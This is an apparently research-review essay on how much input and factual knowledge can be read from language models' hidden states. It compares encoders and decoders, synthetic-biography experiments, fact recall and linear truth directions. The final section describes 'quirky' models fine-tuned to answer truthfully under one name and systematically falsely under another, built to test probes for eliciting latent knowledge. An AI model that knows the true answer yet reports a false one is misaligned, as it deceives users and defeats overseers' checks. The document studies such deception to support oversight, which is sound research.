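With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token carries 14.97 bits. Guessing 80% of tokens correctly implies at least 0.8 × 14.97 − 0.72 = 11.25 bits per token, and guessing 90% correctly implies at least 13.0.

Tokens in real text aren't uniformly distributed, though. If they carry 10 bits each on average, a minimum of 11.25 bits is more than they contain. Without the uniform assumption, the same reasoning guarantees only 10 − 0.72 − 0.2 × 14.97, or about 6.3 bits. The measure is therefore better for ranking models than for estimating the number of bits.

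In the experiments, f is a linear map from the vector at each position to a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wang, Ding and Zou fitted one map per model on encyclopedia entries and tested it on 200 texts from each of several other collections. The table shows the results for AG News, a set of news items. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered. BLEU-4 is based on matching runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-1 is based on matching single words.

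| Model | Design | Token F1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 0.888 | 0.355 | 0.952 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 0.877 | 0.658 | 0.894 |
| OPT | Decoder | 0.818 | 0.548 | 0.853 |
| Mistral | Decoder | 0.782 | 0.503 | 0.798 |
| LLaMA2 | Decoder | 0.769 | 0.471 | 0.795 |
| GPT-Neo | Decoder | 0.768 | 0.454 | 0.791 |
| Falcon | Decoder | 0.706 | 0.389 | 0.733 |

Both encoders beat every decoder on token F1, although DistilBERT has about a hundredth as many parameters as LLaMA2. On BLEU, however, DistilBERT is worse than all five decoders. This may be because the most common version of DistilBERT converts its input to lower case. News contains many capitalised names, and BLEU usually counts a missing capital as an error, while ROUGE usually ignores it. If so, some of the differences in the table come from how each model splits and normalises text rather than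 from its hidden states.

Wang, Ding and Zou also tracked recoverability across the layers of two of the models. In RoBERTa-large it declined gradually from the first layer to the last, while in OPT it rose sharply, peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. They call the fall in OPT "forgetting" and attribute it to the decoder's focus on predicting the next token.

### Why the objective could explain the gap

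The definition of mutual information allows any function f, but the experiment allows only linear ones, so these scores can't be measuring mutual information in the strict sense. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that an unrestricted f could recover every token from LLaMA2 as well. The data-processing inequality also rules out any gain of information with depth, so the rises and falls in OPT's scores reflect changes in how much of the input a linear map can read.

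That could still depend on architecture, and Wang, Ding and Zou attribute it to the encoders' bidirectional attention. But a model doesn't need context from either side to retain information about the current token, because in both designs the vector at each position starts out as a representation of the token there.

The training objectives are a more direct explanation. A masked model's final state is used to predict the token at its own position. In the standard BERT recipe, one in ten of the positions that count towards the loss still shows the original token, so training rewards the model for copying that token through to the final state. A causal model's final state is used to predict the next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the state at "is" should point to "Canberra", and nothing in the objective rewards keeping "is" readable. A linear map that recovers each token from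 the state at its own position should therefore work better on a masked model. Wang, Ding and Zou use next-token prediction to explain the late fall in OPT, and the same explanation would cover the encoders' lead.

A cleaner test would keep the attention pattern fixed and change only the objective. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) did this with encoders, although it probed for grammar and not for the input tokens. One encoder was trained with ordinary masked language modelling, another to predict a number computed from the character codes of the hidden word, and a third to predict random labels. Probes recovered the tense of a sentence about equally well from the first two models, reaching 88.5% and 88.7% at their best layers, compared with 72.1% at the best layer of the third.

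The change in probe accuracy at the last layer did depend on the objective. Between layers 11 and 12, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.9% in the masked language model, but only from 88.7% to 88.6% in the model trained on character codes. So a network with fully bidirectional attention can lose information in its last layer, and changing the objective can prevent that loss.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a similar pattern across architectures when they scored every layer of three kinds of model on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text. Middle layers often scored higher than the last one, by up to 16%, and the last layer could become too specialised for the pretraining objective. Models that predict the next token compressed their states strongly in the middle layers, whereas masked or bidirectional models changed less. Comparing only final layers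 could therefore put one kind of model at a greater disadvantage than another, so a comparison of architectures should include the best layer of each.

Wang, Ding and Zou give further evidence that token recoverability matters. They continued training three decoders to make the input tokens easier to recover, and performance improved on every task they report. OPT's accuracy at sorting AG News items by topic rose from 70.6% to 76.0%. But they didn't train comparison models on the same text with a different objective, so the extra training could have helped for other reasons.

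Even a perfect token-level recoverability score would be weak evidence about latent knowledge. A lookup table that gives each token its own vector would get a perfect score, yet it stores no facts about the world. Recovering "Sydney" from the states for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" doesn't show whether the model represents the sentence as false. A decoder whose states kept a sentence's truth value but not its wording would score worse on this measure but be more useful to an overseer.

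### The same text for both designs

Weller and colleagues built the Ettin suite, which has matched encoder and decoder pairs in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 2 trillion tokens of text, or a third of that for the largest pair. The two models in a pair differ only in attention and training objective, which change together.

They also trained each finished encoder further as a decoder, and each finished decoder as an encoder, usually for 50 billion tokens. The table shows the results at 400 million parameters. MNLI, which Burns and colleagues used to fine-tune their encoders, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. Retrieval measures how well a model ranks passages for a search query. The generative average covers ten tasks, including TriviaQA, in which the model answers trivia questions without any text to consult.

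| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 6.4 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 | 18.3 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 7.7 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 13.3 |

The encoder does better on implication and retrieval, and the decoder does better on generation. A larger decoder doesn't easily match the encoder on implication, since the 400-million-parameter encoder scores 91.3 on MNLI and even the 1-billion-parameter decoder scores only 89.9. Retraining the decoder as an encoder gives it an encoder's attention and objective, but it still scores lower on MNLI than the model that began as an encoder. A model's current attention and objective are therefore not enough to predict its score, because those used for most of its training also matter.

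TriviaQA comes closest to measuring stored facts, and the decoder has a large lead on it, answering 29.3% of the questions correctly at 1 billion parameters against the encoder's 7.6%. But the encoder has to answer by an awkward method, in which the experimenters add three mask tokens to the end of the question, let the model fill in the first, and repeat. The encoder may have stored more than this method can recover. Retraining it as a decoder, on text it had already seen once, raises its score to 13.1%. That gain may come partly from knowledge the encoder already had and partly from training on the text a second time.

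The ranking reverses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. The 1-billion-parameter decoder scores 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the encoder retrained as a decoder scores 37.0%. Which model seems to know more therefore depends on whether it has to produce an answer or choose one. The next section describes a more direct test of whether masked training makes facts hard to extract, using a bidirectional model trained on invented biographies.

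### Masked and causal training at equal size

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Their main runs used 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in the same order for every model. Attention and objective again changed together during pretraining. But they then fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, so all the models had the same architecture when tested, and any difference between them comes from their pretraining.

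The table gives averages for the 610-million-parameter models. Masked training hid 40% of tokens. Token classification here means finding names of people, places and organisations. In the question-answering tasks, the model finds the answer in a passage.

| Pretraining | Sentence classification | Token classification | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
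| Causal only | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Causal for about a quarter, then masked | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |

Masked pretraining clearly outperforms causal pretraining on sentence classification and question answering. The question-answering average exaggerates the difference, because the causal model failed almost completely on one of the three datasets (0.4, against 39.9 for the masked model). On SQuAD, a more standard test, the causal model scored 69.4 and the masked model 77.8. The causal model was slightly ahead on token classification at this size, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest is because recognising a name depends less on context from both sides.

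The best recipe used both objectives, with causal training first. A model that spent a quarter of its training on next-token prediction did at least as well as the purely masked one in all four categories, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which causal training damages a model's representations.

The ranking also changes during training. On sentence classification, the causal model led 78.6 to 72.5 after 5,000 steps but trailed 83.5 to 86.4 after 40,000. Comparing the two objectives early would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

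The two groups disagree about whether a decoder can become a good encoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave finished causal models another 22,000 steps of masked training. These models scored 88.4 on sentence classification, compared with 87.5 for masked models given the same extra training. In the Ettin suite, retrained decoders never caught up with the encoders on MNLI. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of pretraining. A causal model learns from every token, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones, so starting with causal training helps most when there is little text.

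The share of training spent on masked retraining may also matter. Both groups used roughly 50 billion tokens for it, which was a third of the total for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues but about 2% for Weller and colleagues. After only 2,000 steps of masked retraining, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' causal models were also still well behind, scoring 47.9 on question answering against 63.6 for the masked models.

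All these scores measure performance on tasks, usually after fine-tuning that changes the whole network. A model could learn to judge implication during fine-tuning even if it had no usable truth direction beforehand. No published study appears to fit truth or fact probes to matched pairs like these, but anyone could run one because the Ettin models and more than 200 intermediate checkpoints are public. A fair comparison would probe both models at the end of each statement, where the decoder has seen all of it, and fit a new probe with a control task at every layer. The retrained models would be especially useful because comparing frozen and refitted probes could show whether changing the objective moves the truth direction.

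### What a left-to-right model can't know yet

A decoder's architecture prevents its state at "Paris" from reflecting a later "Italy", regardless of the training objective or text.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoders multiple-choice questions about a passage, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first. When it came last, accuracy fell to 54.5%, about the same as with no passage.

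Write Q for the question, O for the options and C for the passage. In a left-to-right model, each state is a function of the tokens so far, h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t). If the passage comes last, the states at the options are h_O = f(Q, O), and therefore

I(h_O; C | Q, O) = 0.

No probe, however powerful, can extract information about the passage from these states beyond what the question and options already provide. The final position can still attend to everything, so the model could in principle answer just as well. But it has to match the passage to the options at that position, using representations of the options that it computed before processing the passage.

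Ok and Lee tested two other explanations. One was that the models had forgotten the options by the end of a long passage, but they could repeat them correctly 94.7% of the time, slightly more often than in the normal order. The other was that the format was unfamiliar, but showing the models five worked examples added only 3.1 points. Instruction tuning also made little difference to the gap, which across nine pairs of models averaged 14.7 points for the base versions and 14.1 for the tuned ones.

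Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Replacing the option states with those from a run in the normal order raised it by 6.0 points, although a few models became less accurate. Both results support the explanation, because both interventions give the model option states that reflect the passage.

A third intervention is less convincing, because blocking attention in a trained network seems to disrupt more than the connection it was meant to test. Ok and Lee kept the normal order but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell to 42.5%, compared with 54.5% when the passage came last. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% with attention blocked, but scored about 93% with the passage last.

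Other architectures help to show which part of the design is responsible.

| Model | Design | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoders | Causal attention | 69.3 | 54.5 |
| FalconMamba-7B | Recurrent | 72.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (one dataset) | Recurrent-style and ordinary attention mixed | 66.8 | 46.7 |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | Encoder-decoder | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 77.6 | 78.0 |

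FalconMamba has no attention step. It reads from left to right, carrying forward a fixed-size summary. Its gap is slightly larger than the decoders' gap, while the models that can look in both directions have almost none. Ok and Lee also count BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT as support, since order made no difference to these encoders either. But all of them scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

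The loss is avoidable in the final answer. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse with the passage last (75.5% against 87.4%), but still better than without any passage (66.4%). When it reasoned step by step before answering, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0. The reasoning comes after both the options and the passage, so the model's states during reasoning can combine the two.

The same limit applies to any probe on a decoder. Suppose a document makes a claim and then presents evidence against it. A truth probe at the last word of the claim can reflect only what the model knew or had read by that point, so a low score there wouldn't show that the model had missed the contradiction. Repeating the claim after the evidence and probing the second copy should work better, judging by the gain from repeated options, although Ok and Lee tested answers and not probes. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit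 for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) gives a similar warning about measuring how much context changes a word's representation. A lower score for a causal model doesn't show that it is less sensitive to context unless the experimenter has controlled for the word's position in the sentence.

### Diffusion language models

Dream is a diffusion language model, a newer class of model that could help separate the effects of generating text from those of reading it left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Its training resembles BERT's, except that the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all. In one common version, the developer draws a random number t between 0 and 1 for each training text and hides each token with probability 1 − cos²(πt/2). On average, this hides half the tokens at t = 0.5 and about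 98% at t = 0.9.

Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder, so the two models are unusually closely matched. Qwen2.5-7B loses 16.4 points when the passage comes last, and Dream loses none. The conversion changed both attention and objective and added more training, so the pair doesn't isolate a single cause. But together with the equation above, the comparison is good evidence that the order effect comes from reading in one direction rather than from Qwen's original training text.

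Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model from scratch on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. Both trained for 20,000 steps, but the autoregressive model reached its lowest loss on held-out text at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. The two models therefore finished at different stages of learning, which would complicate any comparison of their hidden states. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino ran each experiment only once.

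Vicentino compared training and generated text, not hidden states, and there appears to be no published study that probes a diffusion language model for truth. An experimenter would have to choose a layer, a position and how many tokens to leave masked. The amount of masking matters because a statement that reads as false in full may not yet have a truth value while half its words are masked.

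## How the training text decides which facts can be extracted

The matched pairs in the Ettin suite hold the training text fixed and change the network. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead kept a decoder and its next-token objective the same and varied only how the text presented a set of facts. This change raised the share of questions the model could answer from about 10% to 97%.

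### A hundred thousand invented people

Real facts are hard to use in this kind of experiment because a model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or seen that very question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this by inventing 100,000 people. Each has a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The employer determines its city, but a program drew the other five attributes independently at random, so nobody could guess them from the name or from each other.

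Each person has a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute. It might begin "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continue with where she grew up and studied. The program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, every person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

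Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style decoder with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies for about 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The pretraining data included the test group's biographies, but the model was never trained on questions about them.

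The model had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. With full fine-tuning, it answered questions about the half of the biographies used for fine-tuning almost perfectly. But on the other half, the best accuracy from any fine-tuning method was 9.7%. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which directly follow the name in the text and had an accuracy of 33%.

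A larger network (682 million parameters) also failed after 1,350 passes through the text. Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause either. Allen-Zhu and Li tried LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and it did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

What did help was varying the pretraining text.

| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on the test half (%) |
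|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

Training length was the same for every model, so with five biographies per person, each biography appeared about a fifth as often. Each fact still appeared about as many times, but in more varied text. A small Llama model gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-2.

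Mixing the questions into pretraining also works. When each person had a single biography and questions about half of the people made up 80% of the training text, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%. The model first learned the answers to the training questions and later linked them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

In the terms used earlier, the facts in the single-biography model are hidden rather than destroyed, because the model still produces them when given the opening sentences of a biography. Someone who tested the model only with questions would conclude that it had never learned them.

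### Where an attribute becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to find out why. In the first, position-based probing, they fed a biography into the pretrained network and took the last layer's hidden state at six places, each just before an attribute. In "She spent her early years in Princeton", that place is the word "in". At each place they trained a linear classifier to predict each of the six attributes, including those that come later in the biography, for a total of 36 tasks. They froze the network apart from a small trainable adjustment to its input vectors, so the probe is nearly linear.

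Because the biographies are invented, a probe can't learn where Anya Forger works by training on other people's biographies. If it predicts her employer from text that hasn't mentioned it, the information must come from the network. Most probing studies lack this safeguard. A probe trained on enough labelled sentences about real cities, for example, might learn some geography itself.

In the single-biography model, the probe could reliably predict the employer's first token only from the position just before the employer, where its accuracy was 99.5%. One sentence earlier, just before the major, its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common token. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies, the probe reached 99.9% at the first of the six positions, before the text had given any attribute.

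Next-token training explains the difference. In the single-biography text, the model always predicts the employer after seeing the name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Any combination of these that identifies the person reduces the loss, so the network can store something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question supplies only the name, so this lookup fails. When the order of the facts varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model then has to predict it from the name alone.

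Another variation supports this explanation. With five wordings in the fixed order, the probe at the first place predicted the employer with 5.5% accuracy. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the wordings and order but replaced every "she" or "he" with the person's full name, accuracy rose to 98.1%.

Query-based probing omits the biography and gives the network only the person's full name, between a starting token and an ending token. A linear classifier then predicts each attribute from the last layer's state at the ending token. The network is again frozen, with a somewhat larger adjustment to the input vectors because a bare name is unfamiliar input. Across versions of the text, the probe's accuracy closely tracked that of the fine-tuned model's answers. Fine-tuning on questions seems to give access to facts that the network already attaches to the name, and to do little for other facts.

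These results make comparisons between architectures harder to interpret. Two networks with the same design and objective trained for the same length of time on the same facts, but their training text presented those facts differently. At points well before a passage mentioned the employer, one network scored 2.4% or less on that fact and the other scored 99.9%. Encoders and decoders trained on different text could easily differ just because of the text.

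### How well-documented people help the others

Rewriting an entire training corpus several times is impractical, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether variety in part of the text is enough to make facts in the rest extractable. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, to the original 100,000 people, who had one shuffled biography each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only and tested it on the original group. Accuracy rose from 4.4% without the celebrities to 86.8% with them, although the text about the original group hadn't changed. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

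Both probes also found the original group's attributes at earlier positions, closer to the name. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to associate attributes with names. For this to help, however, the celebrity text has to resemble the rest. Replacing it with Wikipedia and books improved the model's English, but the model still extracted the biographical facts poorly. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

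Ordinary web text describes many people repeatedly, so a model trained on it is unlikely to fail as badly as the single-biography model. If the findings carry over, it should fail mostly on facts that appear rarely or in only one form.

### The same network with masked training

A fixed order should matter less for a model that attends to the text on both sides of a word. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li gave their GPT-2 network full attention and trained it to fill in masked words, for almost twice as many steps as the decoder. They called this model GBERT. At test time, they followed each question with exactly as many masks as the answer had tokens, which revealed the answer's length.

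GBERT did well on birth dates and majors but mostly failed on the other four attributes, even when trained on varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to how masking treats multi-word answers. If training hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the visible "WA" is an excellent clue, so the model learns to link the two words to each other and not to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent, so none of them helps to predict the others, and the model has to link each to the name. Many majors are single words, so there is no other part of the answer to predict them from.

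The masking rate makes this worse. Training selected 15% of words and replaced 80% of those with a mask, so each word had a 12% chance of being masked. When one word of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" was masked, the other three were also masked only about one time in 600 (0.12³). The test questions always mask the whole answer. A higher masking rate, or the variable rate of a diffusion model, would make training more like the test, so GBERT's failure may not extend to every bidirectional model. The same weakness could have contributed to the low TriviaQA scores of Weller and colleagues' encoders, which also had to fill in masked answers.

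GBERT differs from the decoder in both attention and objective, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although the explanation is about the objective. Research on the reversal curse comes closer to separating them. A decoder that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary masked language modelling with a masking objective for decoders on four tests of reversal. Both can reduce the problem, so bidirectional attention isn't essential, but the model had to be trained to predict A itself. Even then, linear probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they could retrieve from either end.

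Architecture may still contribute. Masked diffusion models suffer much less from the reversal curse, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) offer an architectural explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They prove for a one-layer model that the same weights can store the link between A and B for both orders, while position affects only where attention goes. Training on one order then also reduces the loss on the other. The usual explanation is that these models learn to fill in blanks anywhere, but the researchers point out that learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" doesn't explain success on "B is ___".

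### Adding new facts to pretrained models

GPT-2 trained only on biographies is very different from a working language model. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) took decoders pretrained on ordinary text and taught them about 10,000 invented people, using one biography for each. They either trained on the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people (staged training), or shuffled the biographies and questions together (mixed training). The table shows exact-match accuracy, in per cent, on questions about the other half, from the paper's March 2026 conference version. Attributes are listed in the order they appear in the biography.

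| Model and training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, staged | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mixed | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B, staged | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed | 57.3 | 61.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 24.2 | 48.9 |

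After staged training, Llama did much better than Allen-Zhu and Li's decoder, perhaps because ordinary pretraining had already taught Llama to attach facts to names. But its accuracy still fell as facts appeared further from the name, except for blood type, which has only eight possible values. Poor storage doesn't explain the errors, since the staged Llama could still complete 97.2% of the biographical facts after learning to answer questions, almost the same as the Llama given mixed training (97.4%).

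Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read attributes from the hidden states that questions produce, and applied it unchanged to those that biographies produce. For most people in the biographies, the probe could read the attribute from the staged model's biography state but not from its question state. The two states were much more alike with mixed training.

A single biographical sentence with the name and the start of the relevant fact, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", gave almost the same probe accuracy as a question, so the grammar of questions does not explain why the facts were hard to extract. The staged model needed the earlier sentences of the biography, as Allen-Zhu and Li's decoder did.

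### Facts that large models store but do not recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens to real facts in large models, which experiments on invented people can't measure. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the roughly 100 words of Wikipedia text that lead up to it, can complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It counts as known if the model can also answer four questions without that text. Two ask for the fact in its original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answers each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers must be right.

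GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. Passes on the same fact are surely correlated, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

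They also affect the comparison between popular and obscure facts, which otherwise looks like the celebrity experiment. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. A modest difference in the chance of passing each test would produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

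The multiple-choice results are better evidence. Models generally did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer (74% against 82.9% for GPT-5), but not when they could choose it from a list, so they had stored enough to recognise it. In models trained to reason, step-by-step reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

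Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing a question had no significant effect. This fits the biography experiments, where the missing context mattered more than how the question was phrased.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside the model for facts that its answers don't express. For each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well different scores rank these candidates:

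K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidate answers used to test Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and its probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly. When the model was asked to judge each answer, its judgments ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight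 correctly. The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, while the external scores had no such training. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what correct answers to these types of question tend to look like.

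The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Both are decoders, so the choice between an encoder and a decoder can't explain the difference. The models' training text or later training might, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned versions, so they can't tell at which stage the difference arose.

### How predicting text can create a truth direction

A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the model's hidden states encode the difference. Next-token prediction doesn't obviously require this, because a model has to predict false sentences as well as true ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that the training text explains why models encode it. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, detecting one helps a model predict the next.

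They tested the idea on artificial sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are their attributes. With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair can only give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be confident when it is correct and spread its guesses when it isn't. If there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on y′ by

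H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain from checking whether a sequence is true is one bit when half of the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller gain was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn a truth direction. The transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. When every sequence was true, checking offered no gain to the fully trained network, and it developed no truth direction.

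Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a small network could do the checking. It retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. In a simplified version, the hidden state has three numbers: a constant 1, one number for Paris and one for Rome. After "the capital of France is Paris", the memorised and stated answers cancel, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 0). After "the capital of France is Rome", they don't cancel, and the hidden state is (1, 1, −1).

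Each error shows up in different coordinates, so no single direction can yet separate true from false for all subjects. Transformers then rescale their vectors to a standard length, a step called normalisation. This leaves the true state unchanged because its length is already 1, but it divides the false state by its length of √3, which shrinks the constant from 1 to about 0.58. The constant shrinks this way for every subject, so a linear probe on it can detect any false statement.

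The evidence from real text and real models is more mixed. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a true sentence about a cancelled vote could count as false. Small transformers trained on pairs of natural sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases as the one-layer network.

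Llama-3-8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its hidden states along the truth direction tended to make the correct ending more likely again. The model therefore uses this direction when it predicts text, as the theory requires.

The development is more gradual across Pythia-6.9B's training checkpoints. The table gives the share of facts the model completed correctly and the AUROC of a probe that predicts whether the preceding statements were true.

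| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 |

Memorisation and the truth direction developed at the same time, perhaps because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the direction in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several ways it could form.

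The argument about loss should also apply to masked models, which could predict a hidden word better by representing whether the surrounding statements were true, but these experiments used only decoders. The argument depends on the training text, because "true" in the artificial sequences means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject. If most documents repeat a misconception, the same process would place it on the true side of the learned direction. A probe on that direction would then track what people write, much like the human simulator in the vault example.

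## A transformer and a recurrent network trained to give false answers

A probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks what people say give the same results wherever people are right. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a model that represents the correct answer internally but outputs a different one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues built models that do this when given a cue.

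"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, fine-tuned on true-or-false questions that each mention a name. The models learn to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a faulty rule that produces systematic errors when it is Bob. The questions cover twelve subjects, including capital cities, the sentiment of reviews and several kinds of arithmetic. Each of eight base models was fine-tuned separately on each subject.

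Suppose Bob's rule for addition is to add one to the first digit of the sum. The model should accept "25 + 17 = 42" when the prompt names Alice and reject it when the prompt names Bob. It should reject "25 + 17 = 52" for Alice and accept it for Bob. Both characters reject "25 + 17 = 60", so only the first two statements can show whether a probe tracks the truth or Bob's answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

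People can label the questions whose answers they can check, but for those questions they can also tell whether the model is being truthful. They want a probe for the questions they can't check. Mallen and colleagues simulate this situation by training the probe only on easy questions that name Alice and testing it on hard questions that name Bob. They know the answers to the hard questions too, but use them only to grade the probe.

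A probe could fit the training data by detecting either whether the statement is true or which answer the model is about to give. The two always match when the model answers as Alice, but not always when it answers as Bob. On statements where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that detects truth has an AUROC of 1, while a probe that detects the model's answer has an AUROC of 0 if the model imitates Bob perfectly.

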